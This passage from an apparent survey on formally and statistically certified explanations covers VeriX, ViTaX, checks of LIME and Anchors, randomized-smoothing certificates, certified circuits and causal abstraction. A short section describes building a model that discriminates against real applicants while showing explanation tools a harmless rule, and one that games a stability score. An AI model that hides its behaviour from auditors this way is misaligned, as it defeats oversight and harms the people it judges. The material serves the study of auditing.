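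The paper's own example shows how easily a person can miss an explanation. A small decision tree predicts that a user will read a text if it is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. This rule has the same form as the alarm's. For a text with all three properties, the paper concludes "by inspection" that {short, new thread} is the only abductive explanation, but {short, known author} also guarantees the prediction. The theorem recovers this second explanation from the contrastive explanations, {length} and {thread, author}.

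Finding contrastive explanations and computing their smallest hitting set is often quicker than searching directly for the smallest sufficient explanation, according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023). *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. An auditor checking whether an applicant's sex could play any part in a decision can therefore search either kind of explanation, provided the search is exhaustive.

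### How a verifier settles one query

The alarm has only eight inputs, so a person can check each step by hand. A network that takes brightness values has infinitely many, and a neural network verifier has to cover them all. Suppose that the alarm runs on a tiny network that computes

s = x₁ − max(0, 1 − x₂ − x₃)

and sounds when s > 1/2. This gives the right answer for all eight inputs, but the signals can now also take values between 0 and 1. The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks.

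To test whether the explanation can leave out x₂, the verifier fixes x₁ and x₃ at 1, lets x₂ range from 0 to 1, and passes these ranges through the network in one calculation. The sum 1 − x₂ − x₃ lies between −1 and 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 and s is exactly 1 for every value of x₂ in that range.

Freeing x₃ as well is harder. The sum now lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU's output between 0 and 1, and s between 0 and 1. That range includes values on both sides of 1/2, so the bounds are inconclusive. The verifier therefore splits the problem where the ReLU bends. If x₂ + x₃ is at least 1, then s = 1 and the alarm sounds. Otherwise, s = x₂ + x₃, a linear formula that is easy to minimise. Its minimum is 0 at (1,0,0), which is a counterexample. A large network can have thousands of bends, and each can double the number of cases, so the search can take a very long time.

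The explanation also depends on the radius. If each signal can fall by at most 0.2, s stays at 0.8 or above, so no signal needs to be held fixed and the explanation is empty. At a radius of 0.6 the explanation is {x₁}, and at a radius of 1 it again contains two signals.

### VeriX on digits, road signs and an aircraft

VeriX combines the remove-and-verify algorithm with a verifier called Marabou. For each pixel, it checks whether the output stays within the tolerance δ when that pixel and all the pixels already freed change by up to ε and the rest stay fixed. It starts with the pixels whose change affects the model's confidence least, since the explanation can probably omit them. On MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. Each explanation took about three minutes.

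Some verifiers calculate bounds but do not split cases, so they sometimes return "unknown". When this happens, VeriX keeps the pixel. The explanation is still provably sufficient, but it may no longer be minimal, and the average explanation size on MNIST rose to 331 pixels.

The explanations often include what is absent from an image. For a handwritten "2", VeriX marked pixels in the white stroke and also black background pixels that have to stay black so that the digit doesn't become a "0" or a "3". A heatmap that highlights only the stroke would omit those background pixels.

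Wu and colleagues also tested a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, using images from a camera on its right wing. The explanations traced the centreline and the more distant line, along with a region at the bottom of the image where the centreline might have been. The researchers suggest that, with ε at 5%, modest changes such as different brightness in different weather will not compromise taxiing. The proof does not support this, because it covers only changes to pixels outside the explanation, and a change in the weather would also affect the pixels inside it.

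### Certifying against one dangerous confusion

VeriX treats every change of class as equally bad. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* presents a method called ViTaX that lets the user name the mistake to guard against, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for "60 km/h". A verifier then calculates the lowest possible score for "stop" and the highest possible score for "60 km/h" when the top-ranked pixels, and only those, each move by up to ε. Writing y for the original class, t for the dangerous one and A for the set of pixels, ViTaX looks for the largest A from the top of the ranking for which

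lowest score of y > highest score of t.

ViTaX thus guarantees that the model still prefers "stop" to "60 km/h" even if every pixel in A changes by up to ε. This is almost the reverse of a sufficient explanation such as VeriX's, which marks the pixels that must stay as they are rather than those that can change. A user who confused the two heatmaps would draw the wrong conclusion from both.

The researchers tested ViTaX on MNIST, on handwritten letters, on a German collection of road signs called GTSRB and on the aircraft task. Their main comparison used 100 correctly classified images:

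| | Digits, ViTaX | Digits, VeriX | Road signs, ViTaX | Road signs, VeriX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of features marked | 121 | 472 | 31 | 765 |
| Push towards the dangerous class (fidelity) | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Trials without a switch to the dangerous class when the marked features stay fixed and the rest change | 97% | 99% | 70% | 93% |

The fidelity score measures how much the worst allowed change to the marked pixels raises the model's output for the dangerous class. ViTaX selects pixels for this effect and VeriX does not, so ViTaX's advantage is unsurprising. The comparison of explanation sizes is even less informative. A small set of pixels makes a sufficient explanation easier to take in, but in ViTaX it means that the proof holds only for changes to a few pixels. The paper notes that a more robust model produces a larger set.

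In the last row, the researchers kept the marked pixels and replaced the others with pieces of images from the dangerous class. For road signs, the model then switched to that class in 30% of ViTaX trials. This does not contradict the guarantee, which covers changes only to the marked pixels. The guarantee also does not cover a switch to a third class, since the evaluation required "stop" to score higher than "60 km/h" but not higher than every other sign. ViTaX's main attraction is that it uses limited computing time to check the mistake most likely to kill someone.

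### Checking explanations that come without proof

The same tools can test explanations from other methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's outputs near one input, and Anchors uses sampling to find a rule that almost always preserves the prediction, but neither comes with a proof. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked both on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

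One of their models classifies animals. For a pit viper, Anchors explained the prediction "reptile" by the animal's lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. But a toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. The researchers' tool corrected the explanation to no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Each of these six features rules out one of the six other classes, much as the black pixels around the "2" rule out other digits.

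They then trained models on five datasets about people and explained the prediction for every distinct record. For each explanation, a logic solver searched for an input that matched it but received a different prediction. The table gives the share of explanations for which the solver found such an input.

| Dataset | Records | LIME shown wrong | Anchors shown wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% |
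| Lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% |

These figures judge both methods by a standard that neither was designed to meet. LIME does not guarantee a sufficient set, and Anchors guarantees only a high probability, so a single strange counterexample should not count heavily against it. But people read such rules as "whenever these facts hold, the model decides this way", and the audit shows that this is usually false. One reason is that the rules can be too short. On the German credit data, Anchors listed 2.2 features on average, while the proved explanations had 9.0 in the ordinary version and 6.3 in the smallest possible one. Anchors did well on the lending data, where one or two features usually determine the prediction.

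Sampling gives similar results for images. Wu and colleagues took the part of each image that Anchors had selected and pasted it over other images from the same dataset. They did this 1,000 times per image, and only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for road signs held every time. They list 100% for VeriX, but that figure is not comparable because VeriX's proofs cover changes of at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for road signs, whereas these tests replaced the whole background.

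### Inputs that could never occur

Like marginal Shapley values, sufficient explanations can be criticized for considering inputs that make no sense, such as the 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. Even if only such an applicant would change the prediction, the algorithm adds a feature to the explanation to rule them out.

One answer is to restrict which inputs the proof must cover. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives every feature a lower and upper bound, and *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) considers only inputs that obey known rules about how features go together. If the alarm's wiring guaranteed that x₂ was on whenever x₁ was, then {x₁} alone would be a sufficient explanation. The proof would then depend on the wiring and would not cover a broken cable.

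Limiting changes to a fixed radius is the other common answer, but it only partly works. A small ball around a photograph contains many images with speckled noise that no camera would produce, but excludes the same road sign seen from a different angle. The radius is also hard to choose. For one handwritten "0", Wu and colleagues found that a radius of 1% left no pixels in the explanation, because no change that small could alter the prediction. With a very large radius, few pixels can change without altering the prediction.

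Counting strange inputs is sometimes the right choice. An engineer building a safety system may want the worst case included because sensors fail and attackers look for unexpected combinations, though a loan applicant has much less reason to care about it.

### Explanations too long to read

Few people can do much with a list of 181 pixels, and Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that explanation size is a problem for the field. Better search helps somewhat, and *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reports smaller explanations than VeriX. But for some models, no short sufficient explanation exists. If a prediction depends on nine features, a list of two is easier to read because it leaves out features that matter.

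A sufficient set keeps the prediction unchanged with probability 1 when the other features vary at random. A user who can accept some risk can relax this requirement. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) studies sets for which the probability only has to reach a chosen level. In the alarm example, {x₁} keeps the alarm sounding with probability 3/4 when x₂ and x₃ are independent and each on half of the time, so it qualifies at any level up to 3/4. Explanations become shorter, but they depend on an assumption about how the other features vary.

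An ordinary abductive explanation fixes exact values, such as "age = 40", so it does not cover someone aged 41. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces single values with sets of values, which would allow a statement such as "age between 35 and 50", and shows that the hitting-set relation still holds.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proves statements that relate several features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level in a model of heart-attack risk. In that model, which has 13 inputs, ordinary abductive explanations let 38% of the features vary on average and fixed the rest at exact values. The new explanations fixed no feature at an exact value, but they required 51 inequalities. An exhaustive simplification reduced one version to about four, but it ran out of time on larger networks. A short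 formula that relates several features may still be harder for a doctor to use than a longer list of plain facts.

### Guaranteeing confidence as well as the class

A sufficient explanation guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) therefore defines an explanation's minimum confidence threshold as the model's lowest confidence in its prediction across all inputs that match the explanation.

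They also adapted the remove-and-verify algorithm. At each step, a solver finds the lowest score that any matching input could receive, and the algorithm frees the feature being tested only if that score stays above a limit the user sets. Holding more features never lowers this score, so one pass is still enough to make the result minimal.

For one person in the Adult data, the model was 98% confident in its prediction. An ordinary explanation with five features guaranteed only 51% confidence, barely enough to keep the predicted class the same. Another explanation, with six features, guaranteed 89%. It dropped age and occupation from the original five and added capital losses, working hours and marital status.

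The researchers explained 100 predictions of each class in four datasets. In a dataset of emails with 57 features, the model's average confidence for one of the two classes was 92%. Ordinary explanations for that class used about 13 features and guaranteed a confidence of 52% on average. Raising the guarantee to 89% took about 19 features. In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class, the algorithm could improve the guarantee without adding features.

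In these guarantees, "confidence" means the model's own score, which may differ from the chance that the prediction is right. A proof that the score stays above 89% is therefore most useful when someone has separately checked how often predictions with that score are correct.

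## The case for statistical certificates

VeriX needed minutes to explain a 784-pixel digit, and an ordinary photograph classifier takes 150,528 numbers as input. Researchers who favour statistical certificates think a bound that holds with high probability for a model of that size is worth more than a proof about a small one, because people use the large model. They can get such a bound for a model of any size by running it many times. Most of these certificates concern whether an explanation, or the prediction it supports, stays stable when the input changes.

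### Explanations that change while predictions stay the same

*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can drastically alter its heatmap without altering the prediction. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) cites five other papers from 2019 and 2020 on the same weakness.

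Slack, Hilgard and colleagues manipulated the model instead of the input in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of an input, and these copies often don't resemble real data. Someone can therefore build a model that discriminates against real applicants but follows a harmless rule on the altered copies, and the explanation will show the harmless rule.

Explanations can also be fragile when nobody is attacking them. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, describe a photograph that a Vision Transformer, a common type of image classifier, labelled "goldfish". The label stayed the same when they kept only the quarter of the picture with the highest SHAP scores and set the rest to zero. When they restored one more patch, the label changed to "axolotl".

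Xue and colleagues call an explanation stable if restoring more of the picture never changes the prediction. Such an explanation is sufficient in the restricted case where every other feature either keeps its value or is blank. They divide each picture into 64 patches, so an explanation with 16 patches leaves 48 others and about 281 trillion combinations to check. They therefore use two weaker guarantees. One is that the prediction stays the same when up to r patches are added to the explanation, and the other is that it stays the same when up to r patches outside the explanation are removed from the full picture.

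### From random masks to a radius

Randomised smoothing replaces a model with the average of its outputs over many randomly altered copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee of this kind for predictions, using random noise, and pointed out that it works with arbitrarily large networks. For explanations, Xue and colleagues use random masks, because noise can let part of a hidden patch show through. Their method, multiplicative smoothing or MuS, has three steps:

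1. Generate a random mask that keeps each patch with probability λ and sets the others to zero.
2. Run the original model on the masked picture to get a probability for each class.
3. Repeat with other masks and average the probabilities. These averages are the output of the smoothed model.

This output can't change quickly. Suppose two versions of a picture differ in k patches and we apply the same random mask to both. The masked versions differ only if the mask keeps at least one of those patches, which happens with probability at most kλ. Otherwise the original model receives identical inputs and gives identical outputs. A class probability can't change by more than 1, so the average changes by at most kλ.

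The leading class can therefore lose at most kλ, and the runner-up can gain at most kλ. The prediction is safe as long as the gap between them is at least 2kλ, which gives the radius

r = (g_A − g_B) / (2λ).

Here g_A and g_B are the smoothed model's two highest class probabilities. Xue and colleagues calculate them with only the explanation visible when certifying the addition of patches, and with the whole image visible when certifying removal.

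Suppose that λ is 1/8 and that the smoothed model gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.80 and "axolotl" 0.10. Then r = 0.70 / 0.25 = 2.8, so adding any one or two patches can't change the label. This guarantee covers 1,176 different additions, none of which has to be tested. If the gap between the two probabilities were 0.20, r would be 0.8, which is too small to certify even one added patch.

Averaging over every possible mask of 64 patches would take 2⁶⁴ runs. But the proof requires only that each patch be kept with probability λ, and the patches need not be independent. Xue and colleagues in effect place the patches around a dial with 64 positions, spin it once and keep the patches that land in a fixed part of the dial. This produces only 64 different masks, so the software can average over all of them. The MuS bound therefore always holds, unlike the other certificates in this section.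 Each prediction requires 64 runs of the original model.

A smaller λ allows a larger radius but leaves the original model with less to work with:

| λ | Average number of patches kept from the whole picture | Average number kept from a 16-patch explanation | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 8 | 1 patch |
| 1/4 | 16 | 4 | 2 patches |
| 1/8 | 8 | 2 | 4 patches |

### A certificate for a different model

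The MuS guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, which can disagree with the original. For example, the alarm f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) can be smoothed with independent masks and λ = 1/2. When all three signals are on, the original alarm sounds, but only 3/8 of the masked versions of that input set it off, so the smoothed alarm stays silent. No other input gives a higher share, so the smoothed alarm never sounds, which makes it perfectly stable but useless.

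The formula also fails to certify some of this stability. With only x₁ and x₂ on, the smoothed alarm gives "silent" a probability of 3/4 and "sounding" 1/4, so r is 1/2 and the formula certifies nothing, even though the prediction can never change.

One reply is to deploy the smoothed model, which is reasonable if it is accurate enough. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a Vision Transformer, the older image network ResNet50 and the language model RoBERTa on masked inputs, and tested each on 2,000 photographs or tweets. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, but less sharply for the Vision Transformer and RoBERTa than for ResNet50, perhaps because their design copes well with missing parts of the input.

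The certified radii were also very conservative. When the researchers attacked 250 pictures directly, predictions often stayed the same after changes to as much as half of the picture, whereas MuS can't certify changes to more than 4 of 64 patches at λ = 1/8.

### Sampling the original model

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid the problem of the substitute model by testing the original. They estimate its stability rate, which is the share of all ways of adding up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. Their algorithm draws N additions at random, runs the model on each and counts how often the prediction survives. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true rate if

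N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Setting both ε and δ to 0.1 gives N = 150. If 141 of 150 additions, or 94%, leave the prediction unchanged, an auditor can be 90% confident that the true rate is at least 84%. N doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the model, which is the main attraction of this approach.

The researchers tested three image classifiers on 2,000 photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. They obtained informative bounds for additions of up to 100 patches, far more than MuS can handle. Explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient-based methods on photographs, but the differences between methods were less clear on tweets.

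They also offer a certificate they call hard stability, which requires the prediction to stay the same under every sampled addition. With ε and δ at 0.1, this takes only 22 samples. The theorem establishes with 90% confidence that at most 10% of additions change the prediction, which is weaker than the worst-case guarantee the name suggests.

An explanation can have a high stability rate even if adding a single patch, like the one in the axolotl example, flips the label. An explanation that keeps a quarter of 196 patches leaves out 147, and there are 10,879 ways to add at most two of them. Each left-out patch appears in only 147 of these additions. If one patch always flips the label and nothing else does, the stability rate is 98.6%, and 22 random samples will miss the patch about 74% of the time. A MuS certificate with a radius of one patch would rule out such a patch, but only for the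 smoothed model.

If an auditor increased the sample to 6,905 random additions and none changed the prediction, they could be 99.9% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all additions would change it. A sample that large would almost certainly detect the patch, but it could still miss a combination that makes up one in a million additions, which an attacker might find by searching. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their certificates may not be enough in some high-stakes settings. A stability rate is better suited to accidental changes, provided that random additions resemble the changes that occur in use.

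Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ at 1/2 or above, often makes the model more stable with little loss of accuracy. They explain this with the all-or-nothing games from Shapley's proof. Smoothing multiplies the weight of each group T by λ^|T|, so it weakens interactions among many features the most. For the alarm, the weights of 1, 1 and −1 become 1/4, 1/4 and −1/8 at λ = 1/2, which add up to the 3/8 found above.

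### Certifying a heatmap pixel by pixel

The certificates discussed so far concern the prediction that an explanation supports. Anani and colleagues certify the heatmap itself. They simplify it by marking each pixel as in the top K% or not, then add random noise to the picture 100 times and recompute the heatmap each time. They certify a pixel as important or unimportant if they can be 99.9% confident that its probability of getting the same mark under this noise exceeds a threshold τ. They leave all other pixels grey.

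A certified pixel keeps its mark under any change to the picture smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R measures the straight-line distance between the two pictures. The main experiments used σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, so R is about 0.10. Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels out of 255. If the pixels are scaled in the same way, 0.10 allows a change of two or three levels in those 100 pixels. This is relevant to invisible tampering, but a different X-ray machine would change the picture much more.

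Raising τ gives a larger radius but requires more samples. At τ = 0.95, even 100 identical marks aren't enough, because a pixel with a true probability of exactly 95% would produce them 0.6% of the time, and 99.9% confidence requires that chance to be at most 0.1%. In the experiments, the share of certified pixels fell to zero at this τ for almost every method. Computing time also limits sampling. RISE, which builds a heatmap by covering random parts of the picture, uses 6,000 masks per heatmap, so 100 noisy copies take 600,000 runs of the model. The researchers limited the study to 100 pictures because sampling takes so much computation.

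In a comparison of 12 attribution methods on five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels when applied to the input, despite its uniqueness theorems. RISE and LRP, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, did best overall.

Two gradient methods had very high certification rates at the last layer of the ResNet-18 network. Their heatmaps there were an almost constant grid, which noise hardly altered. The researchers also placed four pictures in a square and used each method to explain the class of one. The certified pixels from these two gradient methods fell on the correct picture about as often as expected by chance.

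These certificates, like those from MuS, apply to a smoothed object, in this case the majority result over noisy copies of the input. An attacker might therefore still be able to change the single heatmap that ordinary software displays.

### Certifying a circuit against changes in its examples

Researchers usually find a circuit by giving a search algorithm a set of examples, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles. Swapping a few examples can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deleting each example with probability p, running the search on the rest and repeating this 1,000 times. The method keeps a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, again with 99.9% confidence.

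Suppose that someone alters r of the examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the alteration makes no difference to that run. The alteration can therefore lower a component's share of the runs by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ still has a majority if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 1/2, which gives

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down.

For images, the paper sets τ to 0.95 and p to 0.6, so r is 1 and the certificate covers a change to one photograph. The proof shows that the component keeps a majority, but not that it stays above 95%. Repeating the whole procedure on the altered examples could therefore drop it from the circuit, even though the paper describes the certified circuit as unchanged.

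The computation is fast because the software scores each photograph once and reuses the scores. For one class, 1,000 repetitions took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary circuit.

The main test used circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier with 3,840 candidate components. The researchers switched off everything outside a class's circuit and measured how often what remained recognised that class. The table gives each method's result at its best circuit size.

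| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Components kept, ordinary | Components kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the same photographs used to find the circuits | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| Objects in unusual settings (six classes) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |

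The gains depended heavily on how the search scored components. With two other scoring rules, certified circuits reached 82% on ImageNet, compared with 80% and 81% for ordinary circuits. On a Vision Transformer, the difference was at most about two percentage points.

The last row of the table shows impressive recognition, but it is evidence against the circuit as an explanation of the network. A faithful circuit should fail where the network fails, and this one classifies 94% of the pictures correctly while the network classifies only 7%. The test is also lenient because it used only pictures of each circuit's own class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

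For the language model GPT-2 Small, the researchers used 100 prompts per task and certified circuits against up to 59 edits with no loss of accuracy. To reach that radius, they set p to 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in 37% of runs. The edits can be of any kind, including swapping in prompts from another task, so a mixture of 50 prompts from each of two tasks is within 50 edits of both original sets. At a radius of 59, the method therefore can't certify a connection as inside one task's circuit and outside the other's. This applies even to two of the tested tasks, working out who receives a gift and continuing a span of years, which one might expect to use different parts of the network. A very large radius can thus mean that the circuit barely depends on the examples that are supposed to define it.

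### Stable, but not necessarily true

An explanation that lists every feature is trivially stable, because there is nothing left to add that could change the prediction, but the reader learns nothing from it. Xue and colleagues point this out and also look for explanations with few features. In the pixel study, Anani and colleagues also checked whether deleting the certified pixels lowered the model's confidence. Both checks are sensible, since nobody has to rely on stability alone, but the deletion test is an experiment and provides no guarantee.

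An explanation has to be stable to be trustworthy only if the model itself is stable. This limits another argument defenders can make, that no one can trust an unstable explanation. In the goldfish example, one patch did change the model's output, and a faithful explanation has to show this. Smoothing the model and deploying the smoothed version would reduce the fault, but smoothing only the explanation would hide it.

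Deploying the smoothed model also helps against the kind of deception that Slack and colleagues demonstrated. The stability rate compares masked images only with one another, so a model built to give one fixed answer whenever part of the image is missing would score 100%, whatever it did with complete images. This deception is harder with a smoothed model because its predictions are averages over masked images.

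## The case for guarantees about a network's internal mechanisms

Apart from Certified Circuits, the guarantees described so far treat a model as a function from inputs to outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability partly by its aim of finding the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, rather than only correlations between inputs and outputs. The argument is that a deployed model will meet untested situations, where its behaviour depends on how it computes its answers.

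Engineers who test the gas alarm only while the pump is running can't distinguish its rule from "x₂ OR x₃". Attributions computed against a baseline of "pump running, no gas" don't help, because both rules get the same scores. An engineer who looks inside the network and finds a connection from x₁ to the output has a reason to test the alarm with the pump off.

This argument doesn't count against every input-based method. A proof like VeriX's covers inputs that nobody tested, and in this example the engineers could switch off the pump. The argument is stronger for a model with too many possible inputs to test, where a proof may cover only a small region around each input.

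### Swapping activations between two runs

Patching replaces an activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a different input.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) warn in *Causal Abstraction* against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. They offer causal abstraction as a common theory for patching, circuit analysis and several other methods. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables with a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

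The usual test is an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs, a base b and a source s. The researcher runs the network on s and records the activations of the chosen part. Then the researcher runs the network on b, but with the recorded activations in that part. The algorithm gets the same treatment, and the two outputs should agree:

A(b, with V from s) = f(b, with N from s) for all inputs b and s.

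Here V is a variable in the algorithm A, and N is the matching part of the network f.

The small alarm network from earlier computes x₁ − max(0, 1 − x₂ − x₃) and sounds the alarm when the result is above 1/2. One might claim that its ReLU detects gas, with 0 meaning gas and 1 meaning no gas. The matching algorithm computes G = x₂ OR x₃ and then x₁ AND G. For example, the base input could be (1,0,0), pump on and no gas, and the source input (0,1,0), pump off and gas present. The alarm is silent for both. If the algorithm keeps x₁ from the base but takes G from the source, the alarm sounds. Making the same swap in the network replaces the ReLU's value with 0, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1 and the alarm sounds there too. The outputs agree for all 64 ordered pairs of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these tests that agree, is 100%.

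### Right answers from a different mechanism

A network can get every answer right and still fail this test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a network for "x₁ AND x₂" with two internal units,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂.

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1, which gives the correct answer for all four inputs. The claim being tested is that h₁ represents x₁ and h₂ represents x₂.

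If the base is (0,1), the source is (1,0), and h₁ is swapped, the algorithm has x₁ = 1 from the source and x₂ = 1 from the base, so it outputs "true". The network has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.50, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false". The network and the algorithm disagree on six of the 32 possible tests (16 for each unit), so the accuracy is 81.25%.

The two small weights of 0.05 cause the failure. For the input (1,1), the large weights add up to 0.95, so the network passes the threshold only because each unit also carries a little of the other signal. An account that assigns one signal to each unit omits this contribution. After a single training step that penalised the failed swap, accuracy rose to 100% and the four ordinary answers stayed the same.

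The failed swap is evidence only against the proposed account of how the network works. No input can put the original network in the state (0.45, 0.50), so the failure doesn't suggest that the network will ever give a wrong answer.

Larger networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) rotates the space of activations and swaps directions in that space instead of single neurons. Larger networks also have too many pairs of inputs to test them all, so researchers usually test a random sample. Geiger and colleagues say they rarely see perfect accuracy in complex networks, but a higher score gives more licence to reason about the algorithm in place of the network.

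Reporting an average is reasonable for scientific work, but it is a weak basis for a safety claim. A reader can't tell from a score of 95% which swaps failed or whether a dangerous case is among them. The score may also cover only the final output. The axioms in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* are stricter and require each step of the interpretation to approximate the corresponding step of the model.

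### Circuits certified over a region

Hadad and colleagues use a proof instead of a sample, though they prove a simpler claim. A circuit shows which parts of a network are enough to reproduce its output, but not what those parts compute. The parts can be neurons, filters (small pattern detectors in an image network) or larger units, depending on the level of detail the researcher chooses.

The circuits introduced earlier, which stay within δ of the full network throughout a region Z, are what they call input-robust. Verifiers normally check one network at a time, and this property involves two. The researchers therefore combine the two into one, in what they call a siamese encoding:

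1. They copy the circuit and place the copy beside the full network, so that both read the same input.
2. In the copy, they freeze everything outside the circuit.
3. They ask the verifier whether any input in Z makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.

If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the circuit has its certificate.

The result can still depend on the choice of frozen values. In the alarm network, a circuit that contains only the connection from x₁, with the ReLU frozen at zero, matches the network perfectly for the input (1,1,0). But a ReLU value of zero means "gas", so freezing it there assumes what the alarm is supposed to detect and makes the ReLU seem irrelevant. If we instead freeze the ReLU at 1, its value for (1,0,0), the circuit no longer raises the alarm for (1,1,0).

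A patching-robust circuit has to work for all such choices. For each reference input xⱼ, it must satisfy

‖f_C(xⱼ | C̄ = α) − f_G(xⱼ)‖ ≤ δ

for every set of values α that the parts outside the circuit can take on inputs in Z. To check this, the researchers give the two halves of the combined network separate inputs. The copy reads xⱼ, while the full network reads some z and passes its activations to the frozen parts of the copy. The verifier lets z range over the whole region. A longer version of the encoding can certify both kinds of robustness together.

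### Four meanings of "minimal"

The full network is always a faithful circuit of itself, so a useful guarantee also has to limit the circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network of six components, which it combines with XOR. XOR outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two identical components cancel out. The components are

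v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0.

After the cancellations, the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it also outputs x₂ for all four inputs.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six components: removing v₁ breaks it, but removing v₆ does not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃}, although removing v₂ and v₃ together does not break it |
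| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components | {v₁} |

The paper's example of the weakest grade is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. Removing any one of these five components breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal.

The usual search procedure is greedy and works like the remove-and-verify algorithm, but on components instead of input features. On the toy network, starting from v₆, it removes v₆ but can't remove anything else. Removing v₅ alone leaves v₄ with nothing to cancel it, and the same problem arises for v₄, v₃ and v₂. Removing v₁ loses the answer. The search returns five components when one would be enough, and a second pass changes nothing.

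Greedy removal worked better for sufficient explanations, where one pass was enough, because adding to a sufficient explanation never makes it insufficient. The corresponding property for circuits, called monotonicity, is that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not.

If monotonicity holds, one greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the resulting circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′. Then some component would be in C but not in C′. When the search tested that component, the circuit without it still contained C′ and was therefore faithful by monotonicity. The search would have removed the component, which contradicts its presence in C.

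Hadad and colleagues also prove that monotonicity follows from certifying both kinds of robustness under two conditions, one of which is that the patching region includes the input region. A component outside the circuit may take any value that occurs in the patching region, while a component inside it must take its value for the current input. When the patching region includes the input region, that value is already among those allowed outside the circuit, so enlarging the circuit can only reduce the number of cases the proof has to cover.

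The second condition is that activations which can occur separately can also occur together. This is a strong assumption, because activations in a network often depend on one another. If one neuron is active only when another is inactive, some of the required combinations never occur.

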